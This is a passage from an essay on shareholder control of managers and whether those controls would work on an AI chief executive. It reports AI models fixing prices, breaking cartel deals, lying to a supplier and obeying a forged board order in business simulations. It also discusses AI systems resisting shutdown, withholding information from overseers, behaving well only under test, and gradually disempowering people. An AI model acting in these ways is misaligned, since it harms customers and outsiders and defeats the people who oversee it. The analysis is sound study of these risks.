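
The 40% comes to about 2.9 percentage points of growth a year, enough on its own to more than double share values over the period. Between 1952 and 1988, share values grew only a third as much, and economic growth accounted for more than all of that increase. The change came at the end of the takeover decade, roughly when one would expect it if shareholders had brought managers back into line.

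But Greenwald and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to lower pay for labour relative to output. Suppose a company has $100 million left after paying for materials. Workers get $70 million, managers waste $10 million and shareholders keep $20 million. If a takeover threat halves the waste, shareholders get $25 million. If instead the company's union collapses and wages fall by $5 million, shareholders also get $25 million, and the share price will probably rise by about as much. Managers have become more careful with the shareholders' money only in the first case.

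Stansbury and Summers, in *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, think workers' loss of bargaining power is the main reason income moved to the owners of capital. They list shareholder activism and "ruthless" management tactics among the causes of that loss, along with weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage. Equitable Growth's *How corporate governance strategies hurt worker power in the United States* also presents the growth of shareholder power as reinforcing the unions' decline.

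Some of the workers' loss may count as corrected drift from the shareholders' point of view. Managers who paid generous wages to avoid quarrels were spending shareholders' money for their own comfort, and shareholders who stopped this got what they wanted. But this cannot account for the effects of a falling minimum wage, which has nothing to do with managers' loyalty. Managers themselves do not seem to have given up much. Executives' pay, which national accounts count as labour compensation, rose severalfold while labour's overall share fell. The 40% is therefore best treated as a generous upper limit on shareholders' gains from better-behaved managers, and the true figure could be a small fraction of it.

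### Restored power for shareholders

The evidence that shareholders regained power is weaker and more mixed. Bratton thinks they can now decide the outcome on matters they consider important. Activists win board seats, and chief executives closely watch the share price. But managers weakened several correctives. They used poison pills and state anti-takeover laws against bidders, and they used their influence over boards to shape their own pay.

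Proxy access shows that shareholders can win a new right without changing who controls the company. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that would have let holders of 3% of a company's shares, under certain conditions, list their own board candidates on the company's proxy form. The Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2011. Institutional investors later persuaded most of the largest companies to adopt similar rules voluntarily, but shareholders have hardly ever used them.

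Hansmann and Kraakman noticed that opponents of such reforms had stopped arguing that managers know best, and instead argued that proxy access would help hedge funds and union pension funds at the expense of other shareholders. Managers won even though they had lost the argument about whose interests the company should serve. In 2011 Hansmann and Kraakman added that they had always expected the shareholder model to remain biased towards managers in practice, because managers and controlling shareholders would keep finding ways to bend the rules.

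Much of the power that managers did lose went to fund managers and activist hedge funds, which savers can seldom direct. Whether this counts as restored power depends on whether one regards the fund manager or the saver as the principal. The saver has the money at risk, so the claim that shareholders have regained control is true mainly of the institutions that hold shares for savers.

### Countries where large owners never gave way

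The United States is one case, and people know about it partly because it turned out fairly well. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, looked at the twenty largest listed companies in each of 27 mostly rich economies, using data mainly from 1995 and 1996. They traced shares held by other companies back to an ultimate owner, such as a family or a government. Under their main test, an owner with more than 20% of the votes controls the company.

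Only 36% of the companies had no controlling owner. Families controlled 30% and governments 18%. All 20 British companies lacked a controlling owner, as did 18 of the Japanese and 16 of the American companies, but hardly any did in Argentina, Greece, Austria or Belgium. The state controlled 70% of the largest listed companies in Austria and 40% in Italy.

La Porta and colleagues also tried a 10% test and a sample of medium-sized companies, and they compared countries by how well the law protected small shareholders:

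| Companies with no controlling owner | All 27 economies | Stronger legal protection | Weaker legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 20% test | 36% | 48% | 27% |
| Large, 10% test | 24% | 34% | 16% |
| Medium-sized, 20% test | 24% | 38% | 13% |
| Medium-sized, 10% test | 11% | 17% | 6% |

The choice of test matters for companies such as Barrick Gold in Canada, which has no controlling owner under the 20% test but has a family owner under the 10% test. Its founder, Peter Munk, had 79.7% of the votes but only 7.3% of the capital in a holding company, Horsham, which owned 16.3% of Barrick. His claim on Barrick's profits through Horsham was therefore about 1.2%, less than many salaried managers might own.

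Where large owners stayed in charge, managers could not drift far from what those owners wanted, but the controlling family could take more than its share at the expense of outside shareholders. La Porta and colleagues found that pyramids were more common where legal protection was weak. The outside shareholders in such a company are disempowered principals, just as the scattered owners of the Pennsylvania Railroad were, and in many countries no takeover wave ever helped them.

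Later data show how long this can last. Aminadav and Papaioannou (2019), in *Corporate Control Across the World*, classified 42,700 listed companies in 127 countries between 2007 and 2012. More than 75% of the companies in Kenya, Romania and Russia had a controlling shareholder, as did about 80% in Austria and Greece, compared with about 20% in Britain and Ireland. Ownership was more scattered where shareholders could sue managers who abused their position. Aminadav and Papaioannou warn that such correlations do not identify causes, but this one fits the idea that owners will give up control only where the law protects them afterwards.

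If large owners sell out mainly where courts already restrain theft, the American case is less useful for forecasting. The principals who lost control to managers would be mostly those who already had a working corrective when the drift began, and principals without one may do worse. A more hopeful reading is that investors can correct the problem before any money changes hands, by refusing to buy shares without protection. That does little for people who have no choice about dealing with the agent.

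Controlling owners can also prevent reform. Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung (2004), in *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment and Growth*, argue that a family's political influence depends more on what it controls than on what it owns, so pyramids give some families influence far beyond their wealth. These families may use that influence to keep investor protection weak. Bebchuk and Roe had predicted that such owners could block reform indefinitely.

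Hansmann and Kraakman replied that countries would find ways around the blockage, and Brazil is their best example. Brazil's main stock exchange created a separate list, the Novo Mercado, for companies that agreed to protect small shareholders better. Established families could keep their privileges, while new companies that wanted cheap capital joined the new list. The new list succeeded, although a similar German market had collapsed. But Hansmann and Kraakman describe the obstacle it overcame as a century old, so its success does not show that correction is quick.

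Japan is closer to the American case because many of its large companies also had scattered owners. Hansmann and Kraakman reported in 2011 that Japanese law was, on paper, more favorable to hostile bids than Delaware's, yet such bids remained difficult, apparently for cultural reasons. Companies could choose an American-style board with outside directors, but few did. Japanese managers came under stronger pressure with a governance code in 2015, 25 years after the stock market collapsed, and the financial regulator and the Tokyo exchange had to write it.

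The world has not since moved clearly towards the American pattern. Medina, de la Cruz and Tang, in *Corporate ownership and concentration*, describe growing state ownership and the dominance of company groups in several emerging markets, as well as the return of large holdings through institutional investors. Hansmann and Kraakman had guessed that Chinese state bodies would come to prefer profits to political aims, though they admitted that a small shock might reverse the trend. Welsh, Spender and colleagues (2014), in *The end of the 'End of History for Corporate Law'?*, object that the original thesis does not fit how company law has changed, and argue that models giving groups other than shareholders a claim on the company remain important.

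### Corrected for whom?

So far the principals have been the shareholders, and drift has meant managers failing to do what shareholders want. Berle argued for this view in 1931, writing that managers hold all their powers in trust for the shareholders. Merrick Dodd, a law professor at Harvard, answered the following year that companies also have a duty of service to workers, customers and the public, and that managers should be free to honour it. Berle made the practical objection that, until somebody devised enforceable duties to those other groups, releasing managers from their duty to shareholders would leave managers answerable to nobody.

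In the last chapter of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, published the same year, Berle and Means took a position closer to Dodd's. They argued that by giving up control of their property and responsibility for it, shareholders had weakened their claim that companies should be run only for them. But that did not entitle managers to run companies for themselves. Both groups would have to give way to the community once it had worked out a convincing set of obligations, which might include fair wages, security for employees and reasonable service to the public. By 1954 Berle was conceding that Dodd had won the argument, at least for the time being.

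That standard changes how we judge the decades after 1980. A shift of income from workers to shareholders is a success if managers are the shareholders' agents, but it may be a new form of drift if they are the community's agents. Bratton imagines a manager who is perfectly accountable to shareholders, an automaton that only increases their wealth. Such a manager would have no power to stop the company from harming outsiders if doing so would reduce the shareholders' returns.

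Hansmann and Kraakman answer that employment, consumer and environmental law should protect outsiders, since a board with duties to everyone can justify almost anything. This is a good objection to giving managers wide discretion, and it repeats Berle's reply to Dodd. But it works only if those laws actually protect outsiders, and Stansbury and Summers's evidence suggests that American workers were losing such protections in the same decades that shareholders were gaining influence. Hansmann and Kraakman also hoped that share ownership would give workers and investors common interests, but most households own too little stock for dividends to make up for lower wages.

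The legal scholar Lynn Stout went further and rejected the idea that managers must serve shareholders first. In *New Thinking on "Shareholder Primacy"* (2012), she argued that American law does not require directors to maximise shareholder value and gives them wide discretion to sacrifice some of it for others. In earlier work, she and Margaret Blair had compared the board to an impartial court. They argued that workers, lenders and investors all commit resources to a company and cannot easily withdraw them. Each group fears that the others will exploit it, so they all hand authority to a board that takes orders from none of them. On this theory, directors who resisted shareholders in the 1960s were doing their job, and the supposed correctives helped shareholders take control of a board that was meant to be impartial.

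*The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design* (Langlois, 2026) defends the view that shareholders own the company. No contract can cover every decision a company may face, so some group must hold the right to make the remaining ones. Shareholders are the hardest group to protect by contract, because they supply money that managers can divert to almost any purpose. Managers already have so much practical control that giving them the formal rights as well would free them to pursue their own aims. Langlois considers shareholder ownership the least bad arrangement, even if shareholders find their rights hard to use.

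Stout is right about most everyday decisions, since the business judgment rule protects a director who can point to some benefit to the company as a reason. The law is stricter with directors who openly reject the shareholders' interests. Diamond cites a Delaware case in which eBay, a minority shareholder in the website Craigslist, successfully challenged its founders' policy of not trying to maximise the company's value. Only shareholders elect the board and can sue on the company's behalf. These powers make them principals with formal rights, though they do not settle whether directors also owe something to other people.

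### The shareholders' advantages

American shareholders were unusually well placed to regain control. They kept legal title to their shares, and the votes that small holders had found not worth using stayed attached to those shares, so anyone who bought enough shares could dismiss the managers. Shareholders could also sell without permission, which let shares pass from passive small holders to a bidder or fund that had reason to act.

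Outsiders could see from share prices which companies investors thought were wasting money, as when oil companies announced more exploration and their shares fell. Shareholders also had the money to pay lawyers, researchers and lobbyists, and they could refuse to invest more in companies that wanted to raise capital.

These advantages depend on one another. A charity whose trustees choose their own successors may waste a tenth of its income for decades. Its beneficiaries have no shares to sell, no share price falls when the trustees make a bad decision, and no outsider can buy the charity cheaply, run it better and keep the gain. They have to rely on a regulator, a journalist or a donor who stops giving. A small shareholder in a family-controlled company is better off, since she can watch the price and sell, but a bidder who bought every share the family doesn't own still couldn't replace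 the managers.

In the decades between Berle and Means's book and the takeover wave, the owners of the largest American companies had votes that someone could buy, a share price that revealed trouble, and money that managers still needed. Even so, most of these owners had little say in who ran their companies. Anyone who forecasts that other principals will recover control therefore needs to explain what those principals would use in place of these advantages.

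## Which correctives depend on managers being human

Shareholders could use votes, share prices and money to put pressure on managers, but this worked only if managers responded to it. Managers respond to stock options because they would like to be rich, and to the threat of prison because they can be jailed. If companies gave the top job to AI systems, some correctives could stop working even if shareholders kept all their advantages.

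### What the correctives use in a manager

Eugene Fama described the most general of these motives in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980). He thought that in companies with scattered shareholders, the job market provides most of the discipline on managers, and takeovers are a last resort. Boards and other employers watch how a company does under a manager and adjust what they will pay him afterwards, so his bad behaviour eventually lowers his own pay.

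Suppose a chief executive spends $1 million of the company's money on a perk that is worth $300,000 to him. This damages his reputation, and he earns $40,000 a year less from then on. If he has 15 years left to work, he loses $600,000 (ignoring interest), which is more than the perk was worth to him. If he has three years left, he loses only $120,000 and still gains overall. Career concerns therefore restrain younger managers more than older ones. But a limited working life also protects shareholders, because even the most entrenched manager eventually retires or dies. The jump in the company's share price after Walt Disney's death suggests how much this protection can be worth.

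Fama also thought that managers watch one another. Outsiders judge a junior manager partly by the company's results, so she suffers if her superiors are incompetent and gains if she can replace them. She may also report them.

Incentive pay depends on the manager wanting money, and the duty of loyalty depends on the manager fearing lawsuits. Less obviously, boards, auditors and judges rely on the manager's abilities being fairly close to their own. A director may know much less about the business than the chief executive, but can usually follow an explanation and notice when it makes no sense.

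### An AI system as chief executive

Suppose a large American company keeps its shareholders and human directors and remains under the same law, but the board hands the chief executive's work to an AI system licensed from a developer. The system chooses investments, negotiates deals and decides whom to hire. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so the system cannot join the board. In *Do A.I.s Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee argues that the law could make an AI a legal person, able to serve as a director or officer.

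Many correctives work because of what managers expect to happen to them, usually without anyone having to intervene. Correctives can also work because someone blocks a decision or removes the person who made it, whatever that person feels. A takeover does both, since it replaces one company's managers and frightens those at many others. Putting an AI system in charge mainly weakens the first effect, which depends on the manager's hopes and fears.

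| Corrective | What it uses in a human manager | With an AI chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Job market for managers | Career, reputation, years left to work | Fails for the system, survives for its developer |
| Incentive pay | Wish for money | Fails, and training takes its place |
| Legal duties and penalties | Fear of lawsuits and prison | Fail for the system, survive for the company and the people around it |
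| Reports by colleagues | Rivalry, conscience | Weaken, especially if the colleagues are copies |
| Disclosure and audit | Abilities close to the auditor's | Records improve, but understanding them may get harder |
| Dismissal by the board | Willingness to go when told | Improves while the company can switch to something else |
| Takeovers | Fear of losing the job | Replacement survives, deterrence mostly fails |
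| Activists and institutions | Concern for job and reputation | Survive where they can persuade the board |

### Pay and goals

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that lawyers and economists designed pay and penalties for self-interested people, and that these tools fit AI agents poorly. A system with no use for money gains nothing from a stock option. Engineers could perhaps build a system that cared about its own wealth, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve.

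A manager without self-interest might be very good for shareholders. Petrin (2019) suggested that AI could solve the problem of agency costs between shareholders and management. A system with no desire for luxury or leisure will not buy itself a private jet or play golf when it should be working. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, also expect an algorithm to pursue its set goal precisely and thoroughly. The difficulty is then choosing the goal. Somebody has to decide whether the system should maximise the share price over one year or twenty, and what it must never do in the process. Armour and Eidenmüller ask whether anyone would want software to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise the share price quickly.

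Their answer assumes that the system pursues the goal people meant to give it. Developers now train AI models largely by rewarding good outputs, and a model may learn something slightly different from what they meant to reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare these rewards to an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. People fill the gaps in a contract with law, custom and some sense of what others would think of them. An AI system can fill the gaps in its rewards this way only if it has learned to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply the lesson about teachers and test scores to AI, warning that strong rewards for the part of a job that is easy to measure can make a system worse at the rest.

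Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic than Kolt about the economists' tools. They point out that AI agents already hold information their principals cannot see, and that some have deceived people in experiments when their goals conflicted. Hidden information and conflicting goals are what create an ordinary agency problem. They give the example of a mine that yields gold worth either $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the better result from one third to two thirds, but the owner cannot observe it. A $100 bonus for the better result means the miner earns about $33 more on average by working hard, and it raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

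Rauba and colleagues are probably right about the diagnosis. But the bonus works because the owner can safely assume that the miner wants $100. Nobody can be as sure what an AI system wants, if it wants anything. Screening agents before giving them work and monitoring what they do afterwards, two of the other remedies they propose, require less knowledge of the system's motives.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that almost any capable AI system would need computing power and the money to buy it. They propose "algorithmic corporations" that people would own and AI systems would run. Such a company could hold property and be sued. If it harmed someone, it would have to pay damages, which would leave less computing power for its AI managers' goals and so give them a reason to be careful. This could restore a kind of incentive pay for agents that have no interest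 in luxury. But as with Elon Musk's share awards at Tesla, resources that motivate a manager can also make that manager harder to remove.

### Lawsuits and prison

A court cannot imprison software, and the duty of loyalty makes little sense when applied to it. Armour and Eidenmüller observe that algorithms act in neither good nor bad faith. They believe that managers' personal liability is one of the main things that stop companies from taking reckless risks at other people's expense, and that it disappears when no human makes the decisions.

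Armour and Eidenmüller imagine a taxi business that puts each self-driving car into a separate company run by software. If a car worth $50,000 causes an accident that costs the victim $2 million, the victim can recover little more than the car. Armour and Eidenmüller would make the company liable even if no one had been careless, and require it to carry insurance. Alternatively, the law could make shareholders pay the damages in proportion to their holdings, which would give them a strong reason to find out what the software was doing.

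The company in the thought experiment still has human directors, whom shareholders can sue. But a Delaware court holds directors liable for poor oversight only if they failed so badly that the court doubts their good faith. A director who received regular reports about the AI system and believed them would almost certainly not be liable. The law would therefore put much less pressure on this company than on one whose chief executive could go to prison for signing false accounts, unless the human who now signs this company's accounts understands what the system has done.

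Punishing an AI deters misconduct only if the penalty falls on the right agent, which may be hard to identify. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and calls in models from other companies, and together they route the connection through a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say which one approved the plan.

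Language models learn from human writing, so they may behave as if they feared the law. Claudia Biancotti and colleagues tested this in *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), named after the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They told a range of models to act as the chief executive of a financial firm that could misuse customers' money to pay its debts. They then varied the instructions, for example by improving the firm's prospects or tightening regulation, and estimated how each change affected the decision. The models differed greatly in how readily they took the money. Changes in expected profits, regulation and attitudes to risk generally moved their choices in the directions economists would predict.

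Deterrence may thus still partly work on AI systems because they have copied people's habit of responding to it. But the models in the study were responding to a written scenario that specified how strict the regulator was. An AI system that ran a real company for years could judge for itself whether it would be caught. The models tested are also now well out of date.

### Testing before appointment

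Shareholders stand to gain most from AI managers in the information they can get about them. A board chooses a human chief executive from interviews, references and a record that partly reflects luck. It could run an AI candidate through a thousand simulated years in business, with a takeover bid in one and an opportunity to hide losses in another, and then repeat any of them with a single detail changed. Kolt notes that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that they could never run on people. The system can also log everything it does. Enron's directors did not find out how much Andrew Fastow was making from his partnerships, whereas any auditor could search a complete log of an AI system's transactions.

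Kolt adds that the reasoning a model writes out before acting can be too long for anyone to follow and may not accurately describe what produced the action. Kolt also cautions that a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a trial of this sort built by Andon Labs, an AI safety company. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, managing stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each run starts with $500, and the score is the average final balance across five runs. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with $11,181.87, according to TechFeed.

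In another version, several models run competing vending machines. Three models from different developers competed in July. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that they could email one another but knew each other only by human pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to an account quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut both rivals. TechFeed puts the final balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

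Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a different business simulation. The model also falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price.

Kolt argues that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, whereas human agents cause it through disloyalty. That was a fair description of earlier models, but it fits these results badly, because the models were good at the job and forming a cartel served the goal they had been set. A shareholder might even welcome the extra profit until the company was prosecuted. Cartels harm outsiders, and Armour and Eidenmüller expect such harm to become the main concern of company law once software runs companies.

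The simulations also show the advantage of testing. Before any real customer overpaid, they revealed a tendency to fix prices, which a job interview would rarely reveal in a human candidate. A developer that learns of such behaviour can retrain the model and send the correction to every company that uses it.

### Removing an AI chief executive

Lucian Taylor estimates that boards behave as if firing a chief executive cost at least $200 million. An AI system needs no severance pay, has no friends among the directors and can leave its successor a complete record of its work. If the next version does worse, the board can restore the old one the same day. Shareholders benefit greatly from being able to replace the system so easily, at least while the company can still manage without it.

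Takeovers can discipline managers even at companies that are not bought. Suppose raiders buy five out of a hundred companies each year and replace whoever runs them. Human managers at the other 95 will be more careful because they could be next. AI systems that do not mind being replaced will carry on as before, so the raiders will improve only the five companies they buy. However, if all hundred use copies of the same system, a raider who discovers a fault at one company may enable the developer to fix the rest within days, although all hundred will have the fault until someone discovers it.

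A system that did mind being replaced would be easier to deter with that threat, but it would also have a reason to resist. Kolt warns that agents could become able to prevent people from shutting them down, and that stopping one in the middle of important work may cause heavy losses. After ten years under an AI chief executive, a company may employ nobody who knows how to do the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system with its own goals could also resist by withholding the information its human controllers would need to decide whether to switch it off.

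Roberto Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) considers an extreme case of this problem. According to a review in Jotwell, it starts from the theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that owners need not foresee everything that may go wrong, because somebody has the right to decide what to do when it does. That right is useless if the company cannot turn its AI off. Tallarita concluded that good corporate governance can help for a while, but that governments will need legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation. A company that licenses one of several competing systems is far from this situation, and dismissal probably works better there than it does with people.

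### AI colleagues

Human managers work with people who may want their jobs or object to what they do. An AI chief executive might work mostly with other AI agents, including copies of itself.

Anthropic and Andon Labs have tried this on a very small scale. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, finding suppliers, setting prices and selling snacks and novelties to staff. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and put it under an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

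Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. The shop started to make money, though Anthropic thought this may have been despite Cash.

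Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both responded enthusiastically. Neither recognized that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures until another employee told them.

A simple procedure did more good than the AI boss. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer, and it then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but more realistic ones. Such procedures don't require the agent to want or fear anything, which may be why they carry over from human organisations more easily than targets and pep talks.

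The AI agents running the shop also had trouble recognising who was in charge. Claudius once announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, after a colleague invented the votes. When the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested the system, someone gave it an AI-generated document saying that the board had suspended Cash's authority. Cash accepted the decision, and everything in the shop became free. An agent that obeys its board without argument improves on many human chief executives only if it can tell the board from an impostor. These were 2025 models, and their successors are much more capable.

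Fama's argument depends on some colleagues gaining by exposing misconduct, but Claudius had no career to advance by exposing Cash. A company could assign other agents to look for misconduct and reward them for finding it. Kolt considers AI monitors promising but warns that they are susceptible to the same faults as the agents they watch, and that their failures could do more harm once people trust them.

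### The developer behind the system

An AI system may have no career, bank account or fear of prison, but its developers and operators do. A company could tie the developer's fee to its own share price, sue over a defective product or change suppliers. The developer might even care more about its reputation than a human manager does. If 500 companies each pay $20 million a year for the same system, and a scandal drives away a tenth of them, the developer loses $1 billion in annual revenue.

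The developer has a weaker incentive to serve any single customer well. It loses at most $20 million a year if one company leaves, and it may gain more than that by having the system favour its own products. Kolt suggests that developers may expect AI agents to serve the developers' commercial interests to some degree. He also describes a sale in which the same developer supplies both the buyer's and the seller's agents. A human adviser who worked for both sides would have to disclose this to them.

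Armour and Eidenmüller would place liability for harm on the company that uses the AI rather than the vendor, because the company decides how to use it and can usually prevent harm most cheaply. This makes sense for software that a company trains on its own data or can at least inspect, but is less convincing for a system that only the developer can examine or retrain. A company that paid for such a system's mistakes would want a contract that let it recover the money, but a small customer might not get one.

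Moving the incentives to the developer relocates control again, so somebody has to check the developer. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The investors had no formal say, but Microsoft, one of the largest, prepared to hire Altman and key members of the team. Tallarita noted that hiring them would have amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The board soon took Altman back. It had the legal power to remove its agent but in practice could not use it.

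Investors may not be able to control the developers either. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want profits, then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up for the benefit of humanity. Those individuals may use this power well, but a company that relied on shareholders to discipline its AI supplier would be depending on principals who have given away much of their power.

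### When the monitors are human, and when they are not

If an AI system replaced the chief executive, the directors, analysts, judges and people who vote shares would still be human. If the system made 10,000 decisions a day and the directors could examine 20, they would see 0.2% of them. Kolt cites three law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point out that it is nearly contradictory to ask people to check systems built to outperform them. An agent's reasoning is harder to check when the reviewer cannot follow it, although the economist Robin Hanson denies that cleverer agents are generally harder to control.

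Few boards have prepared for this. Armour and Eidenmüller report that only 3% of American public companies had a technology committee in 2013. They are still hopeful about independent directors. Outside directors are usually at a disadvantage because every business is different, but problems with data and software are similar across companies, so a director who has learned to question an AI system at one company can use that skill at another.

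The business judgment rule protects only directors who have informed themselves. If directors approve an AI system's proposal after reading a persuasive summary by the same system, it is unclear how well informed they are, and judges would face the unfamiliar task of deciding.

The obvious response is to automate the monitors as well, and asset managers have begun to. JPMorgan's fund managers have replaced their outside proxy advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ. The Wall Street Journal reported that it would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to the firm's portfolio managers, so people still decide how to vote.

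Cheap analysis could considerably improve oversight, including oversight of human managers. Suppose a proper study of one chief executive takes an analyst two days and costs $2,000. An index fund manager with shares in 4,000 companies would have to spend $8 million a year to study them all. If an AI system could do the work for $5 a company, the total would be $20,000. Index fund managers would then have much less excuse for studying staggered boards in general but not whether a particular chief executive does the job well.

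AI agents might also help small shareholders act together. In the earlier example, a holder of 0.01% stood to gain only $10,000 from a $5 million campaign and so did nothing. If 2,000 such holders each promised $2,500 on condition that the others did too, they could pay for the campaign and each come out $7,500 ahead if it succeeded. Finding 2,000 willing strangers used to be impractical, but software could make it easy. The free-rider problem would remain, but it would be less severe because the arrangement collects nothing unless enough people join.

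Companies will adapt to automated readers. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2020) that companies whose filings got more downloads from computer programs made those filings easier for machines to process. They also avoided words that a widely used program counted as negative. An AI chief executive could do this far more thoroughly by testing a thousand versions of a proposal on a copy of the fund managers' model and sending out one that the copy approves.

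When both sides are automated, the monitor's independence matters more than its intelligence. Two copies of one model may overlook the same illegal contract, as Cash and Claudius did. Buying the monitor from a different developer should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence, since the three models that agreed on a minimum price for drinks came from three developers. That agreement collapsed because each model's score depended only on its own balance. A fund manager would need to give its voting system a similarly separate goal, such as the long-term value of its savers' holdings, and then check that the system was pursuing it.

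Savers could also give the instructions themselves, through AI agents that vote for them. The effect would depend on what savers told the agents to do. Some savers in Vanguard's trial chose to always vote with the company's board, and an AI agent with that instruction would approve whatever the board put forward, including proposals written by an AI chief executive.

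## The precedent in the dispute over gradual disempowerment

Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists' half-century of research on unreliable agents should calm some fears about AI. He was replying to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had imagined a society that delegates more and more to AI systems that pursue measurable targets. Companies would raise their profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. People would gradually lose their influence over society's direction, and eventually the AI systems might stop obeying them altogether.

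Hanson treated this as a claim about agency cost. When a principal can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn more than the job would otherwise pay, which economists call an agency rent, and the principal gets less of what they wanted. Hanson expected these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated. Suppose people delegate work worth $100 billion and lose $10 billion of it in this way. If better agents double the value of the work, the loss should double to $20 billion, leaving people with $180 billion instead of $90 billion. People would be worse off with the better agents only if the loss exceeded $110 billion, eleven times the original. Hanson knew of no research suggesting such a disproportionate increase.

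Economists have found many things that make agents harder to control, such as hidden information, results that depend heavily on luck, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. They have not found that intelligence makes agents harder to control. Most of their models already assume that the agent reasons perfectly, yet these models typically predict modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who has to hire people to manage the kingdom, and he doubts that the child would be better off with stupider advisers.

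The history of the public company, which Hanson does not discuss, supports his view of the size of ordinary losses from delegation. Researchers who compared companies run by managers with those run by owners mostly found little difference in profits. But a shareholder can lose no more than she paid for her shares, and if she has divided her savings equally among a hundred companies, a collapse like Enron's costs her 1% of them. People cannot spread their risks across many societies in the same way, so the average loss from delegation is a poor guide to a danger that might come only once and be irreversible.

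### What the models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in 2020. They asked Christiano whether his story needed unusually large agency rents, and he said it did not. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate them and eventually have more influence over the future than people, even if people were richer than before. Models of agency measure the rents an agent extracts, but not what the agent later does with them. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who buys a gun with her earnings and shoots the principal. The shooting is not an agency rent, so the models would not count it.

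Carlier and Davidson also found that economists had hardly studied the case Hanson was writing about. After a long search, which included asking several contract theorists, they knew of only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Nearly all models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Such a principal can write a contract that discourages the worst ones, so the models rule out a catastrophic surprise by assumption. Carlier and Davidson thought the results of these models depended so much on the details that nobody could yet say how large an AI system's rents would be, and they did not conclude that Christiano was right.

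One response was that real agents surprise their principals all the time, and that if these surprises did much damage that the models missed, economists would have had good reason to write better models. Enron is some evidence for each side. Its directors didn't know what Andrew Fastow was earning, which is the kind of ignorance the models leave out, but Fastow went to prison and Congress soon changed the law.

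Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, thought Hanson had taken this kind of protection for granted. Economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish serious abuse, and rulers have often had no such protection. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. A commenter objected that treacherous ministers have deposed many adults too, so the examples are weak evidence about clever agents unless child rulers lost their thrones more often. The objection is fair, but it does not affect Armstrong's point about institutions.

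Here the corporate record supports Armstrong, although he does not appeal to it. American courts restrained theft by managers, and insiders seem to take more where the law is weaker. The losses found in the research may therefore be modest partly because the courts were strong. Carlier and Davidson add that people who could not enforce their agreements with AI systems would presumably stop using them. Investors do something similar when they refuse to buy shares in markets that protect them poorly, but a citizen cannot so easily refuse to deal with a government or an employer that uses AI.

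### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turn from individual agents to whole institutions and give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer institutions explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, so they have to keep people fairly healthy, educated and cooperative, however anyone votes. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

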